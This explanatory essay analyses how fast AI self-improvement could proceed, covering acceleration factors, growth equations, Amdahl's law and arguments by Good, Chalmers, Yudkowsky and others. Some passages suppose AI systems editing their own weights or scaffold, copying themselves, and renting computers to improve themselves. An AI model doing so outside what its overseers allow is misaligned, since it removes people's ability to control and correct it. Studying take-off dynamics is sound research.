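# The take-off acceleration factor: what sets the speed of AI self-improvement

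## What the acceleration factor measures

The take-off acceleration factor is how many times faster artificial intelligence (AI) improves when AI systems do some or all of the research than it would if people did the research alone. A factor of 1 means that AI makes no difference to the pace. At a factor of 2, one year brings as much progress as two years would without AI's help. "Take-off" usually means the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the size of the factor strongly affects whether that period would last decades or months.

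The acceleration factor has no standard definition. Researchers and AI companies measure much the same thing under the names speed-up, uplift and progress multiplier, and two people using the same word often mean different quantities. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that faster progress in AI capabilities would leave safety researchers and society less time to respond to each new system. It would also widen the gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind. At a factor of 10, a rival three months behind would lack progress that took two and a half years at the old pace.

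### Good's argument and the improvement loop

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and Good did not try to guess what principles they would use.

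The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spelled out the step this depends on. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is better than any human at designing machines. M1 can then design something better than the best machine people can design. People designed M1, so the new machine, M2, is better than M1. By the same reasoning, M2 designs a better machine, M3, and so on for as long as each machine does what it is capable of. Chalmers assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. He also allows for "defeaters" that would end the sequence, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination to continue, or a deliberate decision to stop.

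Good's argument does not determine how fast machines improve, and the acceleration factor is the quantity it leaves open. M2 might be twice as capable as M1 or one per cent better, and it might take a week to build or ten years. The steps can even shrink. A series of machines with capabilities of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would improve for ever without reaching 2. Chalmers was cautious about speed. He took "soon after" to mean within decades, both for the move from human-level AI to something above it and for the later move to superintelligence, though he thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess.

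The *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, describes how people and AI agents share research work inside AI companies. The agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better AI can do more of this work, which in turn yields better AI.

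Ord lists some of the ways the results can feed back into the loop. An AI system could help design faster chips or better tools for making them. It could make the next model cheaper to train, so that the model arrives sooner, or change the training to make the model more capable. It could also adjust its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training, or rewrite its own scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

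An AI system edits itself when it adjusts its own weights or rewrites its own scaffold. A scaffold change needs no training run, so the benefit can arrive quickly. A system can also contribute research to a successor, but the new model must be trained before anyone benefits, and the old system stays as it was. People who picture a program rewriting itself overnight are thinking of self-editing. Most AI progress so far has come from new models, where one round of improvement can take months.

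Both routes count as recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, which then do the same. AISI uses the term only for full automation, with no human intervention needed, while Ord also applies it to partial automation, even when people still do nearly all the work. The wider usage suits a discussion of acceleration because the factor can rise above 1 as soon as AI does any useful part of the research.

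### Labour uplift, acceleration and compounding

The factor itself is a ratio:

acceleration factor = rate of AI progress with AI doing some or all of the research ÷ rate of AI progress without it

An observer can try to measure the top of the fraction. The bottom is a counterfactual, the pace at which the same people with the same computers would be progressing today without AI. Nobody can observe that pace, so the usual substitute is the pace of some earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used such a comparison and found the company's models improving about twice as fast as before. A comparison with the past also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as bigger computers and more staff. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets two conditions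 for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

Labour uplift is a different quantity. It measures how many times more research work gets done because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes an uplift of 10 as if each researcher read, thought and typed ten times faster, living through ten days for every day that passed outside. This is more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much valuable work done as one person. Progress would still be less than ten times faster, because researchers also need experiments, which run at the speed of the available computers.

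A third question is whether the speed-up itself grows. If it stays constant at a factor of 10, every calendar year brings ten years' worth of progress. That would be an enormous change, but the curve of progress would keep its shape, compressed to a tenth of its width along the time axis. If capability would have doubled every year, it would instead double about every five weeks, and that doubling time would stay the same. A developer heading for some ceiling would reach the same ceiling in a tenth of the time.

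A lasting twofold speed-up with no compounding would only halve the wait for a given amount of progress. If the speed-up compounds, progress also becomes concentrated in the later years. Suppose the factor is 2 in the first year, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. Those three years contain fourteen years of progress, eight of them in the final year, whereas a steady factor of 2 would give six. Cotra uses this kind of extrapolation when she warns that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

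### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

To get from labour uplift to the acceleration factor, we need to know what goes into AI progress. One ingredient is compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. Another is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute yields. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute, which many researchers use as a rough single measure of how advanced a model is. A model trained with ten times as much compute as its predecessor, using methods that are three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

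AI researchers work mainly on algorithmic efficiency, and thinking faster does not by itself get data centres built sooner. So if AI is to double the growth rate of effective compute while hardware grows at its old rate, algorithmic efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast. Suppose hardware and efficiency each supplied one unit of growth at first. Doubling the total from two units to four, with hardware still supplying one, requires three from efficiency, a threefold speed-up. If efficiency had supplied two thirds of the growth at first, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI has caused.

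The next step runs from efficiency back to labour. Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas formula from economics, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to some power. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, each has a power of one half:

research output = labour^0.5 × experimental compute^0.5

With compute fixed, four times the labour doubles output and nine times the labour triples it. A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic efficiency therefore takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Cotra adds that the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. She roughly estimates that a sustained doubling of progress takes a labour uplift of 10, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

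METR (2026), in a note on researcher uplift written some months earlier, gives a lower guess: overall research uplift reaches 2 when researcher uplift is around 3.5. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each figure counts. The note leaves out growth in compute, so research output only has to double, which would take a labour uplift of 4 under the formula above. The guess of 3.5 amounts to giving labour a power of about 0.55 instead of 0.5. In Cotra's calculation, research also has to make up for hardware progress that has not sped up, and keep doing so as ideas get harder to find. Both calculations rest on assumed powers that nobody has measured well, and both put labour uplift well above the acceleration it produces. A report that AI has made researchers "five times more productive" is therefore compatible with an acceleration factor of about 2, or less.

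### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Whether the acceleration compounds depends on a race between two things: how much more effort better AI puts into research, and how much harder the research gets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote this down as a formula in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gave no units for either, so the formula helps organise the question but cannot produce a forecast by itself.

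The computer scientist Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets out the case that gives the formula its force. Let I stand for the system's intelligence. Part of the effort comes from outside, from a team of researchers, and we can call that a constant, b. The rest comes from the system itself and grows in proportion to its intelligence, as a × I. With recalcitrance R, the formula becomes

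dI/dt = (a × I + b) ÷ R

where dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence increases. At first I is small, the researchers do nearly everything, and progress is steady. Later the system's own share takes over. If R stays constant, the rate of improvement is then proportional to intelligence itself, and the result is exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the one before.

The acceleration factor is the rate of improvement with the system's help divided by the rate without it. In the same equation, these rates are (a × I + b) ÷ R and b ÷ R, so the factor is 1 + (a × I ÷ b). When the system and the researchers contribute equally, the factor is 2. Bostrom calls that point the crossover, after which the system is the main driver of its further improvement. At a factor of 10, the system supplies nine tenths of the effort. These figures assume that the two kinds of effort add together,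 which is generous given what the previous calculation implied about labour and compute.

Growth is faster still if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. If each doubling of intelligence halves recalcitrance, a system twice as intelligent applies twice the effort against half the recalcitrance, and so improves four times as fast. Its next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes half as long as the last one. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and in this model intelligence goes to infinity by a definite date.

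Benthall replies that recalcitrance may well rise. If it increases linearly with intelligence, as effort does, the top and bottom of the fraction grow together and the rate of improvement approaches a constant. Suppose effort is 2I + 1 and recalcitrance is I + 1, where I is intelligence. The rate of improvement is then 1.5 when I is 1, about 1.91 when I is 10, and about 1.99 when I is 100, and it never passes 2. Intelligence keeps rising, but at a nearly constant rate rather than explosively.

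This example also shows why the choice of baseline matters. At an intelligence of 100, the system contributes 200 units of effort and the researchers contribute 1. The acceleration factor is therefore 201 relative to what the researchers could achieve alone on a problem that difficult, but progress is only about a third faster than it was when intelligence was 1. A large factor on its own is not evidence of an explosion, because it can accompany ordinary growth if progress would otherwise have slowed almost to a stop.

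Benthall argues that recalcitrance should rise because a system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one. He also makes a more specific argument about prediction, since any system improving its own intelligence must in part be improving its ability to predict. A system that predicts by Bayesian inference, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as data come in, could get better in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior probabilities, but by definition those contain whatever the system has not learned from data, so it has no intelligent way of choosing them. Or it could obtain better data, which requires interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that a system working only on its own code will reach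 limits, and that hardware and data matter more.

The limits are real, but Benthall does not show how far away they are. A limit at perfect accuracy hardly slows a system that is still a long way from it. His point about priors is also weaker for a research programme than for a single reasoner. AI researchers regularly find better starting assumptions by designing several kinds of model and keeping the one that learns best, and an AI system could do the same. Benthall could fairly answer that this is a way of gathering data and uses resources of its own. He describes his case as "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, which seems right. But he does show that constant recalcitrance is an assumption, and that the explosion depends on it.

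### The growth equation

Constant recalcitrance and recalcitrance that rises in step with intelligence are two points on a scale. Ord describes a common way of covering the whole scale with one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the system's capability, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent, which Ord writes as r. The speed of improvement is proportional to A raised to the power p. Bostrom's formula fits this form once the system supplies the effort. If effort grows in proportion to capability, the value of p depends on how recalcitrance changes. When recalcitrance is constant, p is 1. When it also rises in proportion to capability, the two cancel and p is 0, which is Benthall's case. If recalcitrance is proportional to the square root of capability, p is 0.5, and if it is inversely proportional to the square root, p is 1.5.

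The exponent p determines how capability grows. Growth is linear when p is 0 and slower than linear when p is below 0. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, and at 1 it is exponential. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means capability in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

For example, if k = 1 and A starts at 1, the solution is (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, e^t for p = 1, and 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5. All three curves start at the same height and with the same slope.

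| Time t | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

For p = 1.5, the asymptote is at t = 2. The curves diverge because each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before when p is 0.5, the same time when p is 1, and about 0.7 times as long when p is 1.5. A quarter of the way to the asymptote, the curves for 0.5 and 1.5 differ by about 14 per cent, which is easily lost in the noise of real measurements of AI capability.

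In the equation, a constant acceleration factor multiplies k, while compounding is reflected in p. Multiplying k by 10 moves the asymptote for p = 1.5 from t = 2 to t = 0.2, but the exponential and the straight line keep their shapes. We therefore can't tell from a measured speed-up alone, however large, whether growth will be explosive. The speed-up indicates how steep the curve is now, but we have to work out p from how the steepness changes.

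Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite. Some factor missing from the equation, perhaps a physical limit, will limit growth before the asymptote, just as an exponentially growing population eventually runs short of room. The hyperbola could still be the best description of a short period in which capability grows by many orders of magnitude. For a forecaster, the asymptote is best read as a date by which the equation must have stopped being true.

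It is also hard to say what A should measure, because researchers have no agreed scale of intelligence. Several recent models use computational efficiency instead. Ord observes that these are models of an efficiency explosion and may give only a lower bound, since AI could also do research that makes systems more intelligent as well as more efficient. The choice of scale also affects whether progress seems to accelerate. Exponential growth in efficiency is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so it can look merely steady. A vertical asymptote appears on either scale, because the logarithm of efficiency goes to infinity on the same date as efficiency itself. Ord's main criticism of the equation is that it treats every improvement as feeding back at once, when each turn of the loop takes a while to complete.

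## The view that self-access, speed and copying make self-improvement fast

People can study, but they cannot add neurons, speed up the ones they have, or copy a colleague's expertise into their heads. A machine might be able to do the equivalent of all three. A group of writers, working mostly in the decade before large language models, concluded that AI would improve itself very quickly once it became good enough at AI research. Ord objected that the growth equation ignores how long each round of improvement takes. These writers would reply that most of that time comes from slow brains and slow institutions, which need not limit a machine.

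Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* sorts the advantages of digital minds over humans into four groups. Hardware gives a digital mind greater serial and parallel speed. Self-improvement lets it change its algorithms, add new mental modules and alter its own motivation. Co-operation covers copying, communication and the transfer of skills. The last group is human handicaps, such as biases and faulty rules of thumb. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, makes a similar case. Access to one's own code, fast thinking and copying matter most for the speed of improvement.

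### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gave the most detailed argument for a fast take-off. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky introduces this by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi's team in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. The reaction grows if this factor is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

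Fermi's pile had a factor of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of its neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. The rest, called prompt neutrons, gave a factor of only 0.9946 on their own, so the pile could grow no faster than the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a factor of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

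Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI in these terms. In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1 because each further gain takes exponentially more work. If an AI invests a million units of work, it gets back only the logarithm of a million, about 14 units. Reinvesting those 14 raises the next return by about 0.00001, and growth stops. In an "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up a process that many others contribute to. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that any single AI would supply more than a small share of total progress. In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is well above 1 and the gains come quickly.

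A pile with a constant factor grows exponentially whether it doubles in two minutes or in a tenth of a second. In both cases p is 1 in the growth equation, and only the pace differs. A take-off could therefore be extremely fast without the hyperbolic growth that comes from a p above 1, as long as it had a good return and a short delay.

Yudkowsky expects short delays because a sensible investor compares returns per unit of time. He contrasts an investment that pays back a hundredfold in a year with one that pays back 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second grows about 6,300-fold in a year. He therefore expects an AI to rewrite its code or rent more computers long before it builds a chip factory. The arithmetic assumes that the system can find another 0.1 per cent improvement 8,760 times in a row. Yudkowsky accepts that code changes will eventually reach a ceiling, but he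 thinks the system will become far more capable than people before then.

He also ranks the ways an AI could use a given amount of computing power. Running more minds helps least, running larger or faster minds helps more, and running better-designed minds helps most. He offers this ranking as an informal judgement and observes that no number of chimpanzees can replace one human researcher.

### Access to code and weights

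Access to its own workings should help a system improve its design. How soon an edit takes effect depends on which part the system changes. Only changes to the scaffold can take effect without changing the model. The training code, which selects the data and determines how the weights change after each example, is just as easy to edit, but an edit does nothing until somebody trains a model with it. The architecture is the arrangement of the calculations, such as the number of layers and how they connect. Weights learned in one arrangement usually don't work in another, so a large change to the architecture also requires retraining. Changes to the weights themselves take effect at once, whether made through further training or by overwriting individual numbers.

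A system could read any of these files without understanding it. A large model's weights, for example, are many billions of numbers, and a system could read every one exactly without knowing what any of them does, much as a person could read out a genome without understanding it. The file contains no explanation of the numbers, and the effect of changing one depends on a great many others.

Yudkowsky expects designed minds to be easier to improve than brains, which he describes as "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code". That phrase now fits the weights of a large model rather well, though in 2013 it was natural to imagine an AI as a program that people had written and could explain. The surrounding code is still readable, but much of the model's ability lies in the weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

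In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that the one absolute requirement for an intelligence explosion is an AI that understands its own design well enough to work in an AI laboratory. A system that could run a household would not qualify, and they point out that many people would not either. Until such an AI exists, the depth and speed of human thought still determine how fast AI improves.

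A system may not need to understand itself fully to improve itself. One of Chalmers's critics argued that nobody can design a greater intelligence without complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied in 2012 that artificial evolution and machine learning can produce abilities that their designers do not understand. Similarly, a system can make a hundred altered copies of itself, test them all, keep the best and delete the rest, without knowing why the best one works better. A brain surgeon cannot copy a patient's brain or restore it to an earlier state. Exact copying and easy reversal, which require no insight, are probably most of what self-access offers at present.

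Trial and error requires a reliable score. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala draws on research into human expertise, which finds that practice without feedback builds little skill. Weather forecasters become good because they face the same task daily and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. A system that edits its code to run faster is like the forecaster, because it can measure the result in minutes. A system trying to improve its judgement about which research to pursue is closer to the analyst, because it can take months to see that a choice was good. Self-editing should therefore be fastest for abilities that are easy to measure, which may not be the ones that limit research.

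Sotala's paper is also relevant to Benthall's point that a system cannot predict better than its data allow. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, even though they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects. If people were already close to the limit set by their data, the best forecasters should have been only slightly better than the rest. Ordinary forecasters evidently had room to improve, at least on questions of that kind.

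Yudkowsky uses chess as an example of progress that came from better design. The computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov with 2.8 billion. But chess has exact rules and the result of each game is known immediately, so it is the kind of problem on which improvement should be easiest.

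### Faster thinking

Some work has to happen in order. For example, nobody could invent the transistor before discovering electricity. Yudkowsky calls the length of such a sequence serial causal depth, and argues that computers have far more of it than brains. Human neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so a person's brain can take at most about a hundred sequential steps in that time, however many neurons work in parallel. A 2013 processor could run about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. By comparison, if people had made one remark every five seconds for the past 150,000 years, they would have made about 10^12 remarks.

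Yudkowsky acknowledges that a single processor step is much smaller than a remark, so these figures do not tell us how fast an AI would think. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that running a brain-like design on electronics instead of nerve cells would give a speed-up of 1,000, which they regard as conservative. They write that a system at that speed could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Einstein took about nine years from leaving school to special relativity, which a speed-up of 1,000 would shorten to a little over three days, still fast enough to support their point.

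They also treat speed as a fallback. If the system's software turns out to be too complicated to improve, the system can move to faster hardware instead. Yudkowsky expected faster hardware to matter little and better algorithms to matter most. The idea of computers designing faster computers had once impressed him, but by 2013 the speed of a single processor had hardly risen for almost a decade, and new chips took too long to make. Take-off would be fast on both accounts, but for different reasons, so evidence against one mechanism does not necessarily count against the other.

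A faster mind still has to wait for experiments and equipment. Yudkowsky remarks that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would mostly make them more frustrated about limited telescope time. Mathematics is at the other extreme, since it needs little besides thought. To tell whether researchers or equipment are scarcer in a field, he suggests checking whether its laboratories close at night. If they do, the equipment sits idle while people sleep, so the researchers must be scarcer. Telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock, and so do the large computing clusters on which AI companies train models and test ideas. By this measure, AI research is closer to astronomy than its reputation as a software field would suggest.

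Loosemore and Goertzel are less worried about slow experiments. They observe that companies complain about good researchers being scarce and expensive, not about physical processes being too slow. They argue that if talent is the limit today, it would be a strange coincidence if experiments were also already as fast as they could be. Greater intelligence would then lead to quicker experiments, perhaps smaller ones that provide the same information.

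The coincidence is less strange than they suppose. A well-run laboratory divides its budget so that the last pound spent on staff adds roughly as much progress as the last pound spent on equipment. If experiments were the tighter constraint, it would buy equipment until they no longer were. Ordinary budgeting therefore leaves both inputs limiting progress at the same time. Yudkowsky applies the same principle to how evolution divides energy between the brain and the rest of the body. Cleverer experiments may still save a good deal of time, but a shortage of researchers does not show that experiments aren't also limiting progress.

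Yudkowsky does describe one way thought alone might shorten the wait. If an AI could work out how proteins fold, it might order custom-made molecules from a laboratory and use them to build fast microscopic machinery. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, after learning from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, but molecular manufacturing did not follow. This is only a partial test, because Yudkowsky had in mind a general intelligence that would go on to use the result. Still, solving the prediction problem left more work to do before anyone could build such machinery than the scenario implied.

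### Copying and Amdahl's law

Training a model is expensive, but it only has to happen once, because any suitable computer can load the resulting file of weights. A thousand such computers can run a thousand copies, each with everything the original learned in training and each able to work on a different task. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom count the ability to be copied quickly and exactly, given available hardware, among the most basic features of software.

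Copying is central to Loosemore and Goertzel's account of an intelligence explosion. Each generation of people has to train its experts from scratch, whereas an AI that became a world expert could be copied immediately to create a community of experts. They identify hardware as the main limit on copying. If the first such system needs one of the world's largest supercomputers, a massive effort might produce hundreds of copies within a couple of years, but not a million.

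The copies do not automatically share what they learn after they separate. If one finds a bug, it can write a note for the other 999 to read, which is quick but passes on only what fits into words. Developers can put the finding into a memory that every copy consults. They can also train the model further on the combined experience of all the copies and distribute the new weights, which transfers skills as well as facts but takes longer. People can share what they learn only through the equivalent of the notes and through years of schooling.

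Yudkowsky illustrates how poor sharing holds a group back with a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov played against the rest of the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The crowd played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. By Yudkowsky's estimate, one brain had beaten a group with roughly 10,000 times as many connections between neurons. He attributed this to the players being able to exchange only words. A team of AIs could have copied the skill of its strongest member to everyone else. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussion, which he admits weakens the example substantially.

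A team of identical experts also shares every blind spot, though, and part of the value of a crowd is that its members make different mistakes. Even with perfect sharing, some of the work has to wait for other work to finish. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If N workers can divide a fraction f of a job between them, and the rest has to proceed in order, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ N)

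When nine tenths of a project can be done in parallel, f is 0.9. Ten copies finish the project 5.3 times as fast as one worker, 100 copies 9.2 times as fast and 1,000 copies 9.9 times as fast. The speedup stays below 10 however many copies there are, because the remaining tenth still takes the same time. If the parallel share were 99 per cent, 1,000 copies would finish 91 times as fast. Once there are a few hundred copies, the share of work that must be done in order therefore matters more than the number of copies.

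A mind that thinks ten times faster finishes all its thinking in a tenth of the time, including the steps that must be done in order. The extra speed doesn't shorten the wait for outside results. The table compares two projects that would each take one worker 100 days. One is all thinking, and the other is 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for experiments. In both, nine tenths of the thinking can proceed in parallel.

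| Who does the work | Thinking only | With 20 days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 100 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 copies | 10.1 days | 28.1 days |
| One mind, ten times faster | 10 days | 28 days |
| 1,000 copies, each ten times faster | 1 day | 20.8 days |

Speed and copying together can give a workforce ten thousand times the thinking capacity, which lets it finish a project of pure thought about 100 times sooner. If a fifth of the project's original time was spent waiting, the same workforce has an acceleration factor of only 4.8. This is an extreme case of the gap between labour uplift and acceleration.

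Amdahl's law describes a single job with a fixed plan. A laboratory with 1,000 copies could instead run hundreds of separate projects, and its total output might rise much more than the speed of any one project. How much this helps depends on whether the field's next advances can be made in parallel or must build on each other. Yudkowsky suspects that they often must build on each other. He notes that Intel had not simply hired twice as many researchers to release new generations of chips twice as fast, and he judges that science as a whole made no more real progress between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite having far more scientists.

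If science gains little from extra scientists because discoveries have to come in order, it will also gain little from extra copies of an AI, which weakens the argument that copying makes self-improvement fast. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, but finds it more plausible that the problem lies in human institutions, which have too few leading roles, direct funding badly and keep old ideas for as long as their supporters' careers last. He says that the sociology of science is not his field, and this explanation favours his conclusion. Copies would avoid some human waste, such as years of schooling, but nobody knows how much of the problem that would remove.

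### The evolutionary argument

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high return on reinvestment is human evolution. Natural selection is a poor designer because it cannot plan and needs many generations to spread even a useful change. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. Yet selection turned an ape's brain into a human one within a few million years.

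Yudkowsky finds no sign that greater intelligence became harder to evolve. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. Brain size seems to him to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so improvement did not require exponentially larger brains.

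The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. When a mutation made thinking more efficient, a species with no use for more thought could have kept the same ability in a smaller brain that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists see the same pattern in lighting, where people can spend more in total when light becomes cheaper.

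Yudkowsky then considers an AI that takes over the role of natural selection by improving itself. Natural selection acted on the brain from outside, and intelligence rose roughly in proportion to the total selection pressure. In the AI, the pressure would come from its own intelligence. This is the case of constant recalcitrance, and his evidence for it is the fossil record.

The fossil record supports a weaker claim than an "explosion". Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably strengthened over time, which would explain the upward bend without increasing returns. The record would then be evidence for a p of about 1 and exponential growth at an unknown rate. He expects any particular system either to stall, if it is too weak to improve on its makers' work, or to break through and keep accelerating. We can't tell from the fossils where the boundary lies.

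The record of human brain evolution is only partly relevant to a designer that edits itself. It is evidence about how hard it is to find better brains, at least for a blind search, and it counts against the idea that the difficulty rises steeply just below the human level. But self-improvement depends on a cleverer designer producing a better design because it is cleverer, and the record contains no case of this, since none of our ancestors redesigned its own brain.

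Engineers may also find different steps difficult than evolution did. Yudkowsky argues that they should find every step easier, because they can aim at a design with no useful halfway stages, such as a freely rotating wheel. But a task can be easier throughout and still become harder towards the end. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if people took 80 years to build the equivalent of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level, because nothing observed supports such an irregular pattern. The history of computing gives some reason to doubt him. Computers mastered arithmetic and chess long before they could recognise a cat, which reverses the order in which evolution reached those abilities. If the order of difficulty differs that much, the rate at which difficulty increases may differ too.

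Another problem is that human achievements do not all come from individual brains. A lone human would not have nuclear weapons any more than chimpanzees do. Language and writing let people accumulate knowledge over centuries, and the more this accumulation explains human achievements, the less brain design does. If accumulation was a threshold that our species crossed once, later gains in intelligence might bring nothing comparable. Yudkowsky replies that we may have barely crossed it, since people still cannot transfer a complete skill directly to another person's brain. He also gives the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little may have helped more than going from a little to perfect sharing would.

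Bostrom makes a simpler argument in an extract from *Superintelligence*, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He argues that minor changes in brain volume and wiring separate us from other apes and had major consequences, so the far greater changes possible in machines will probably have even more profound ones. This argument is subject to the same uncertainty about how much of the difference between us and other apes is due to brain design.

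A selection effect could also mislead us, because nobody observes the planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky reports an analysis by Shulman and Bostrom: if evolution had to pass several extremely improbable steps, observers on a lucky planet should expect those steps to be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are so short that they probably don't include such a step. Luck may explain how animals with brains arose, but it probably does not explain this last stretch, which Yudkowsky's argument uses.

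### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers states the missing step in his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is right, a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than another can design a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

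Let G be a system's intelligence, and let G′ be the intelligence of the best system it can design. For any two systems a and b, with a the more intelligent, the thesis requires

G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

Suppose people can build a machine that is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are. The thesis implies that this machine can build one at least 1.1 times as intelligent as itself, and that after n generations the ratio to human intelligence is at least 1.1^n. A hundredfold increase therefore takes at most 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, and only for those 49 generations.

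Diminishing returns would break the sequence. In an example from Chalmers, successive gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on never raise intelligence more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. The sequence could also fail if there is an upper limit on intelligence, or if intelligence has little to do with skill at designing minds.

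Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, each score is ten times the last, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2 and 3, and the ratio between successive scores falls from 2 to 1.5. Chalmers therefore asks for a measure that fits our ordinary sense of intelligence. He also shows that the argument works without a general notion of intelligence. Programming ability could replace it, provided better programmers can build still better ones and other abilities we care about rise with programming ability.

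In favour of the thesis, he observes that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet his work led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. A designer can also "leap" to a better kind of design that is quite different from the current one, whereas a process that improves only in small steps would get stuck at the best design nearby.

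The Turing example shows that ability matters greatly near the limit of what people can do. It is weaker evidence about whether each generation of AI can build a better one, because Turing invented calculating machines but did not create a more capable version of himself. The comparison also counts who made each discovery first, so someone slightly ahead of everyone else can be credited with nearly all of them.

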